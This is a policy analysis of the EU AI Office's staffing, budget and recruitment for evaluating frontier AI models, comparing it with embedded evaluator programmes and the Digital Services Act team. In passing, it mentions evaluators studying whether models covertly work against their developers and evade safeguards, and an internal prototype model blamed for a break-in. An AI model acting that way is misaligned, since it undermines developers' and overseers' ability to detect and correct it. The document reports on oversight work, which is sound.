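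In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 through an API before its release, with a little extra information from Anthropic. The model did so well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks that METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities without developing more hard tasks. The AI safety unit would face the same difficulty if it relied on API tests alone.

Three weeks after Anthropic's October announcement, the embedded team produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. An outsider with only API access could hardly have determined this, because it depends on how the company's researchers use the model and what they achieve with it. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised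 concern among researchers that leading companies are close to using AI to build more powerful models autonomously.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the supporting evidence. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the report. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw everything were often unsure.

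OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. The table is based on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
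| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

The Apollo Research pilot provides a rough check on the staff time needed for a compulsory evaluation. Six people working for four months provide about 420 person-days, assuming 210 working days a year. This is close to the estimated 400 person-days for an in-depth evaluation of one model for one risk, although Apollo will look at several models and doesn't have to carry out a legal procedure.

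Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's access is "not comparable" to that, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

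OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but considered it a retreat from Altman's promise.

OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove confidential information from what it publishes, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The prototype that OpenAI blamed for most of the Hugging Face break-in was one of these internal models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Embedded assessors can examine models at that earlier stage, but the public may not learn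 what they find.

Apollo's terms are somewhat better. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

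The AI Office has a legal right to much of what these evaluators had to negotiate. It can demand employee-level access where a compulsory evaluation requires it, and OpenAI could not refuse just because it preferred a narrower scope. However, the Office has no power to interview a provider's staff. Von Arx considers such interviews important because employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

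Using the evaluators' work would take fewer resources. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the Commission could request that version from OpenAI under Article 91 if it needed the findings to assess compliance. OpenAI might object that findings about an internal model fall outside the Act, but the request could still get the safety unit evidence that its own staff would need months to collect.

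The new arrangements may also make it harder for the AI Office to find independent experts. SecureBio is a partner in the office's contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and now also works as an evaluator for Anthropic. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the Scientific Panel, runs Apollo Research, which has a team inside OpenAI. The Commission would have to weigh these ties before appointing evaluators from either organisation. Such ties can become close, as with Goodfire, which OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion, according to Mowshowitz. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

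These organisations have also become serious competitors for money and staff. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about seven times the US centre's annual budget, and does not have to spend any of it on enforcing a law.

### The Digital Services Act team

The DSA team supervises the largest online platforms and search engines. Like the AI Office's enforcement units, it is part of DG CONNECT. Its supervisory work took about 138 full-time equivalents in 2025. About 92 were contract agents, 34 were officials or temporary agents, and 12 were national experts on loan. The total covers only work paid for by the companies' fees, so more people than that worked on the DSA in some way.

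At the end of 2025 the team supervised 24 services, and the Commission added WhatsApp in January 2026. Google ran at least five of the 24 and Meta at least two, so the 24 services belonged to at most 19 companies. The team therefore had more than seven full-time equivalents per company. The AI Office's two enforcement units have about 2.4 people for each of the 30 or more model providers that received a letter in August. The gap is probably wider, because the AI Office's figure includes everyone in the two units, even those with other duties.

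The team also spends much more on outside help and equipment. Operational and administrative spending on its fee-funded tasks came to €21.4 million in 2025, about seven times the yearly value of the AI Office's evaluation tender. This included €5 million for intellectual property expertise from another EU body and €1 million for the Joint Research Centre's algorithm specialists, as well as specialised equipment for monitoring compliance and examining digital evidence.

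### The supervisory fee

The supervised companies pay for this. Each year the Commission estimates its supervision costs for the following year and divides them among the providers. Kroet reported that the fee for each platform cannot exceed 0.05% of the provider's worldwide profit in the preceding financial year. The Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 for work in 2025, and €54.8 million in 2025 for work in 2026. The AI Act includes no comparable fee for model providers, and a fee capped by profit would raise little from an AI developer that was losing money.

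The fee gives the team a dependable income. Every company paid the 2025 fee on time, but by March 2026 companies including Meta, TikTok, Google and Amazon had brought 11 court cases over fees from that and earlier years. Defending these cases takes up lawyers' time.

The Commission was slow to hire staff for DSA work even though it had the money. According to Kroet, it hired 51 people in 2024, later than planned. It hired another 80 in 2025, again later than planned, and 26 of them went to its offices in member states. As a result, staff spending for the fee-funded tasks was 28% below the forecast. Together with lower operational spending, this left a surplus of €15.7 million, which the Commission will take into account when it estimates costs for 2027.

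### From first request to first fine

The DSA's duties for very large platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, that December. It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, the first fine under the law. If the Commission sent its first request for information between August and December 2023, the first fine came 24 to 28 months later.

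The team was active long before it fined anyone. By the end of 2025 it had opened 19 proceedings. In that year alone it sent more than 80 requests for information, issued seven sets of preliminary findings and made one company's commitments binding.

At the same pace, the AI Office would issue its first fine between August and December 2028, following its requests of August 2026. It could be slower. Christoph points out that the DSA team had a larger staff and years of experience with EU competition law. The AI Office also faces a dispute about whether the Act covers models in testing, and it may have to evaluate a model before it can prove its case.

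A case about a simpler breach, such as a missing summary of training data, could take less time. The DSA team's first two years are a better guide to how long a contested case about safety testing might take.

A later DSA decision is closer to the safety unit's own work. In 2026 the Commission found that the shopping platform Temu had breached its duty to assess risks, which resembles the duty that Article 55 places on providers of models with systemic risk. According to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #9*, Temu had until 28 August to submit a plan to correct the breach. A board of national regulators then had a month to give its opinion, and the Commission had another month to adopt a final decision and set a period for carrying out the plan. At least two months could therefore pass between the finding and an approved remedy.

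## Recruitment, budget and proposals for a larger unit

The Commission wants to add 38 people to the AI Office in 2027, probably as contract staff in its two enforcement units. The number seems to date from November 2025, when the Commission proposed giving the office new work on AI products. The new staff may therefore do little to reduce the workload of the people who evaluate models. The EU adopted its 2027 budget in late November 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have confirmed that it covers all 38.

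### Which posts the 38 are

On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, the Associated Press reported that the EU was expanding the office by 38 people "who will begin monitoring AI companies" (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). This was premature because the posts still depended on the 2027 budget, as a Commission official had told Soares the day before.

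Politis reported that the Commission was advertising contract positions in the safety and legal units and expected about 40 to become available during 2027. *EU AI Office Hiring 40 Enforcement Staff Signals Q4 Crackdown* (Nair, 2026) lists posts for technology specialists, legal officers and operations staff, with applications due by 8 September. The article is a weak source because it dates the August information requests five days late and gives an outdated staff total, but the deadline fits the other reports.

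The figures of 38 and 40 most likely refer to the same posts. Both concern enforcement and 2027, and 38 rounds to 40. If they were separate, the office would be planning to hire almost 80 people in a year, even though it reached its first target of 140 about two years late.

The figure of 38 probably comes from the Digital Omnibus. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 6 November 2025 that the office wanted 53 more people. Two weeks later, the European Commission's legislative proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), confirmed the estimate of 53 full-time equivalents and added that internal redeployment could cover 15 of them, leaving 38. The Commission does not seem to have explained the connection, but it is consistent with the official's statement to Soares that the 38 would help the office with its "new enforcement tasks".

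In the proposal, the 53 are for supervising certain AI systems, such as ChatGPT, and setting up an EU regulatory sandbox, a scheme due from 2028 in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's guidance. The calculation does not include evaluating frontier models.

If the Commission divided the 38 posts evenly between the two units, the safety unit would grow from 38 people to 57. If it spent half its time on evaluations, it could complete about 15 in-depth studies of a single risk each year instead of ten. But if the recruits spent all their time on chatbots and the sandbox, the number would stay at ten. The real effect is probably somewhere in between, because a biologist hired to examine a chatbot could also help test the model behind it.

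The office took on the new systems on 2 August 2026, at least five months before the first of the new posts, so existing staff have to do the extra work until then. The 15 redeployed people could help, but they won't increase the enforcement units' staff if they already work there.

### What the 2027 budget provides

The Commission drafts the EU's annual budget, and the Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, negotiates the final version with the European Parliament. The Council's *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027* (2026) set out the governments' position on 4 September. They wanted to cut about €1 billion from the Commission's draft of almost €200 billion and expected "stable staffing levels" in the EU institutions.

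Neither demand directly targeted the AI Office's posts. The Council accepted the Commission's own administrative budget except for €8.55 million for a translation agency. It also wanted to hold support spending, excluding salaries, at the 2026 level in most areas. A proposed €55 million cut to the Digital Europe Programme was a bigger threat to any outside work the office funds from it.

Parliament's budget committee voted to reverse all the Council's cuts, according to *The European Union's budget for 2027* (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service (EPRS). Parliament and the Council agreed on 11 November to total commitments of €199.7 billion (EPRS, *Budgetary procedure 2027*, 2026). This is about 0.1% below the Commission's original draft, so most of the Council's cuts cannot have survived. The Council's *Joint text on the general budget of the European Union* (2026) restores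 some administrative spending in full, including €12.3 million for managing the research programme Horizon Europe.

Parliament then approved the budget by 406 votes to 184, with 69 abstentions. The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026) reports that Parliament's negotiators won an extra €300 million for areas including research, transport, border management and humanitarian aid. AI enforcement is not among the areas it lists.

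The 38 posts did not need extra money from Parliament if the Commission had already included them in its draft. They probably survived, since the Council did not target them and the final total is close to the draft. However, the Commission cut €365.3 million from its own draft in October and could have changed its staffing plans at the same time. The number of people who start in 2027 will be better evidence than any of these totals.

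Employing 38 people as contract agents would cost about €4.8 million a year, or one euro in every 41,000 of the EU budget. The Council's limit on staff numbers is therefore a bigger obstacle than the cost of the salaries. Every department can make a similar case for a few dozen people, and if governments agreed to all of them, the Commission would soon be much larger.

The next long-term budget could loosen that limit. For 2028 to 2034, the Commission has asked for 2,500 additional staff in information technology, including cybersecurity and AI, according to heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*. The Commission argued that an earlier 5% staff cut had left it less able to respond to urgent needs.

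### Why hiring is slow

The Commission also has to find candidates who will accept its salaries. In autumn 2025 Transformer found AI Office vacancies paying between $55,000 and $120,000 a year (roughly €46,000 to €101,000), on which EU staff pay little tax. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP, considered these good salaries for almost any other sector, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said that the Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer strong candidates more.

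The candidate also has to be an EU citizen, which excludes most of the British and American researchers who built the field of model evaluation. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, called the pool of AI talent with European nationality "very small". Many of these people move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities with more AI companies than Brussels, such as Paris or London.

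Informal pressure to balance nationalities narrows the choice of candidates further. Baneth did not think there was a fixed quota, but described an "implicit political desire" for staff from across the EU. This constrains a small team more than a large department. If the safety unit had to include someone from each of the 27 member states, it could fill only 11 of its 38 places without regard to nationality.

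Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that selection then takes several months, and that some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. The search for a lead scientific adviser took far longer, in a field where leading companies release new models every few weeks. Applications closed in December 2024, the post was still vacant a year later, and news of Alessandro Abate's appointment came in summer 2026.

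Successful candidates often get only a temporary contract. Under EU staff rules, contract agents in Commission departments can normally stay for at most six years. If the 27 technology specialists the Commission recruited in 2024 are contract agents, the first of them will have to leave in 2030 unless they find another type of post. By then they would know the companies, the tests and the earlier cases better than almost anyone else in the office.

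The Omnibus calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, but the new posts are apparently contract positions. Contract agents are easier to add because they do not take up permanent posts, whose number the Council wants to keep stable. Many specialists may not want a lifelong career in the Commission anyway. But temporary staff have to think about their next employer, which may well be one of the companies they supervise.

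Britain's AI Security Institute has avoided several of these problems by paying more than normal civil service rates and accepting nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. It has also hired some of the AI Office's staff.

### What has improved since 2025

Some complaints from 2025 are out of date. The safety unit has had a permanent head since December 2025, the office has a lead scientific adviser, and the Scientific Panel is meeting.

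Between December 2024 and July 2026, the two enforcement units grew by a net of just over two people a month. At that pace, adding 38 people would take about 17 months. If the office began interviewing in autumn 2026, it could therefore still have vacancies at the end of 2027, even with the full budget. It could hire faster from one large pool of applicants, as the advertisement for both units suggests it wants to do.

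The pay scales, the citizenship rule and the length of contracts do not seem to have changed, and competition for evaluators has become stronger.

### Voss's target of 200

Axel Voss made the most ambitious proposal. In December 2024, he called for more than 200 staff in the safety and legal units by the end of 2025. He based the number on comparisons with other bodies, without estimating how many evaluations or cases the units would have to handle. Virkkunen had promised to expand the Digital Services Act team to 200 people by the same date, and Voss wanted "the same ambition" for AI. He also pointed out that Britain, which had no law to enforce, had more than 150 people working on advanced AI, five times his count for the EU.

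Comparisons of this kind can give very different numbers depending on which companies are counted. The Digital Services Act team had about 7.3 full-time equivalents for each supervised company in 2025. The same ratio would give about 218 staff for the 30 or so model providers that received letters in August 2026, slightly more than Voss wanted. It would give only 87 for the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list of models above the systemic-risk threshold, which is 15 more than the two units have now.

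The lower figure is a better guide to the safety unit's work, because most of the 30 providers do not need complex technical supervision. But it is probably too low for the two units together, since the legal unit must also deal with smaller providers and help national authorities. Supervising a platform may also take less specialised testing than supervising a frontier model.

Voss's deadline was unrealistic, whether or not 200 was the right number. Even if the units kept growing as fast as they have since 2024, they would not reach 200 until 2031.

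### Pour Demain's target of 160

Christoph reported in May 2026 that the civil society group Pour Demain considered the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. Christoph does not explain how the group arrived at 160.

The table uses the earlier estimate that a thorough evaluation of one model for four systemic risks takes 1,200 person-days. It assumes that the safety unit spends half its time on evaluations and has about half of the two units' combined staff, much as it does now.

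| Scenario | Both units | Safety unit | Four-risk evaluations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 72 | 38 | 3.3 |
| With the 38 posts, divided evenly | 110 | 57 | 5.0 |
| Pour Demain's target | 160 | 80 | 7.0 |
| Voss's target | 200 | 100 | 8.8 |

The 38 posts would be just enough to evaluate one model a year from each of five leading providers, provided that the new staff in the safety unit worked on models. Pour Demain's target would allow two more evaluations, which could cover a smaller developer or an urgent case. To evaluate a model from each of the 12 developers every year, the safety unit would need about 137 people, more than even Voss's target would give it. The case for 160 is therefore strongest if the EU wants to cover the leading companies and still have capacity for urgent cases.

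The target is less ambitious than it looks because it is set for 2030. At their recent pace, the two units would have about 160 people by the end of 2029. This assumes that Pour Demain counts everyone in both units. If it counts only the people who work on models, the office is starting with fewer than 72 and would have to grow much faster to meet the target.

The workload will also grow, with 103 to 306 models forecast for the end of 2028. With 160 staff, the two units would then have 0.5 to 1.6 people per model, compared with roughly 0.8 to 1.3 at the end of 2026. Many of those models will be old or closely related, so the ratio exaggerates the work, but it still suggests that 160 people might only be enough to keep up with the growing number of models.

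### The MEPs' letter

Five MEPs from the centre-right, Social Democrat and Green groups wrote to the Commission on 18 May 2026, warning that the growth in the office's resources "does not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", The Next Web reported. The MEPs were Voss, Brando Benifei, Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak and Kristian Vigenin.

They objected to the office's direction as well as its size at the time. The complaint was fair, because the Omnibus was about to add new duties and the Commission had calculated the extra posts mainly to cover them, so the office could grow and still fall behind on its work.

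The Commission does not appear to have published a reply to the letter. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen's answer to Piotr Müller a few weeks later described the current team but not its future workload. The proposal for 38 posts is closer to an answer, but it was not a response to the letter if it dates from the Omnibus estimate of November 2025.

Besides writing letters, MEPs have a direct say in the EU budget. The published list of Parliament's gains for 2027 contains no sign that the AI Office was among its main priorities in the negotiations.

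### The case against a larger unit

The Council's argument for restraint is reasonable. Member states fund most of the EU budget and have their own financial problems, and a new permanent official can stay on the payroll for decades. The need for evaluators is also hard to predict, since automated testing might let a small team do much more in a few years. But the Commission points out that centralising supervision saves national authorities some work. If one team in Brussels replaces part of the work of 27 authorities, total public spending might fall.

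A small team can also do well if it chooses its work carefully, for example by concentrating on the leading developers, as Chloé Touzet recommends. If outside contractors build tests and the Scientific Panel gives advice, the office's staff could spend more time on decisions and evidence. If the office hired quickly, its most experienced evaluators would have to spend months interviewing and training recruits while cases waited.

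But focus can replace staff only up to a point. Three specialists in biological risk who spend half their time on testing could not complete one in-depth evaluation a year. With six, the unit could complete one and have 230 person-days left for a second case. A few hires in the fields with the fewest specialists might therefore achieve more than a general increase in staff.

According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times reported that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement, but it also mentioned fears about competitiveness, which hiring more evaluators would not remove.

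AI companies have their own reasons to worry about a larger regulator, which could send more questions and demand access more often. CCIA Europe has objected to deep access to models and short deadlines in the enforcement procedure. The Commission presented the Omnibus as a way to reduce such burdens and estimated it could save businesses, national administrations and the public €297 million to €433 million. The companies the office supervises may see enlarging it under the same law as inconsistent with that aim.

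A small office is not necessarily easier for companies to deal with. Staff who lack the time or expertise to identify the important documents may ask for all of them, and a company that needs guidance before a release may wait longer for an answer. A larger staff would most disadvantage companies whose documents contain problems that a close reading would reveal. A developer with good safety practices benefits if the regulator can catch competitors that neglect safety.

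### A fee paid by providers

AI developers could pay for their own supervision, as large online platforms do under the Digital Services Act. At the average staff costs of the team enforcing that Act, employing 160 people would cost between €20 million and €38 million a year, depending on their contracts. A fee of 0.01% of worldwide turnover would bring in about €30 million from Alphabet alone.

Turnover would be a better basis for a fee than profit, since some leading AI developers may not be profitable. Charging all 30 or so providers would burden small companies that need little supervision, so it would make more sense to charge only providers of models with systemic risk, perhaps with an exemption for those below a certain turnover.

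A fee would give the office a steadier income and make it less dependent on the annual negotiations between Parliament and the Council. But it would require a change to the AI Act, and some companies would probably challenge their bills in court, as platforms have done. The US government might also describe the fee as a tax on American companies, since they would pay most of it.

A fee would not speed up hiring either. The Digital Services Act team had a dependable income and still recruited later than planned. The AI Office could spend the money sooner on computing time and contractors, but its hiring would still be subject to the same pay scales and nationality rules.

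### Higher pay and other routes

Higher pay would address the problem more directly. An extra €100,000 a year for each of 20 specialists would cost €2 million, less than half the estimated cost of the 38 contract posts. The best-paid would then earn about €200,000, still about a quarter of a $1 million package at an AI company. The raise would not attract people who mainly want money, but it could make the office competitive with Britain's institute and the nonprofit evaluators.

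Raising pay at the AI Office would be difficult because pay scales apply across the EU institutions. Parliament and the Council would have to agree to an exception, and other departments that need cybersecurity or data specialists would soon ask for the same. A narrow supplement for scarce technical skills would be easier to defend than a special scale for the AI Office.

National experts on loan are a cheaper option, because their home administration normally keeps paying their salary. The office already has at least one. A national cyber agency could send an experienced tester for two years, who would return knowing how to evaluate frontier models. But many national authorities are short of AI specialists themselves, and a government with a domestic AI company might have an interest in the cases its expert works on.

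The office can use contractors to get around the citizenship rule. The American organisation SecureBio already works on one of the office's evaluation contracts, although the Commission could not hire most of SecureBio's staff directly. Contracting is especially useful in fields where Europe has few specialists, but the knowledge stays with the contractor when the contract ends.

A more radical option would be to move some of the work to a separate EU agency. In its position on the 2027 budget, the Council of the European Union said it would largely leave alone the budgets of agencies that were starting up or taking on new tasks, but expected staffing in the institutions to stay stable. An agency might therefore find it easier to grow, although the Council still wanted to cut €11.1 million from the planned EU Centre on Child Sexual Abuse. Setting up an agency would take years and require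 new legislation, and the move would distract the few people who already know how to do the job.
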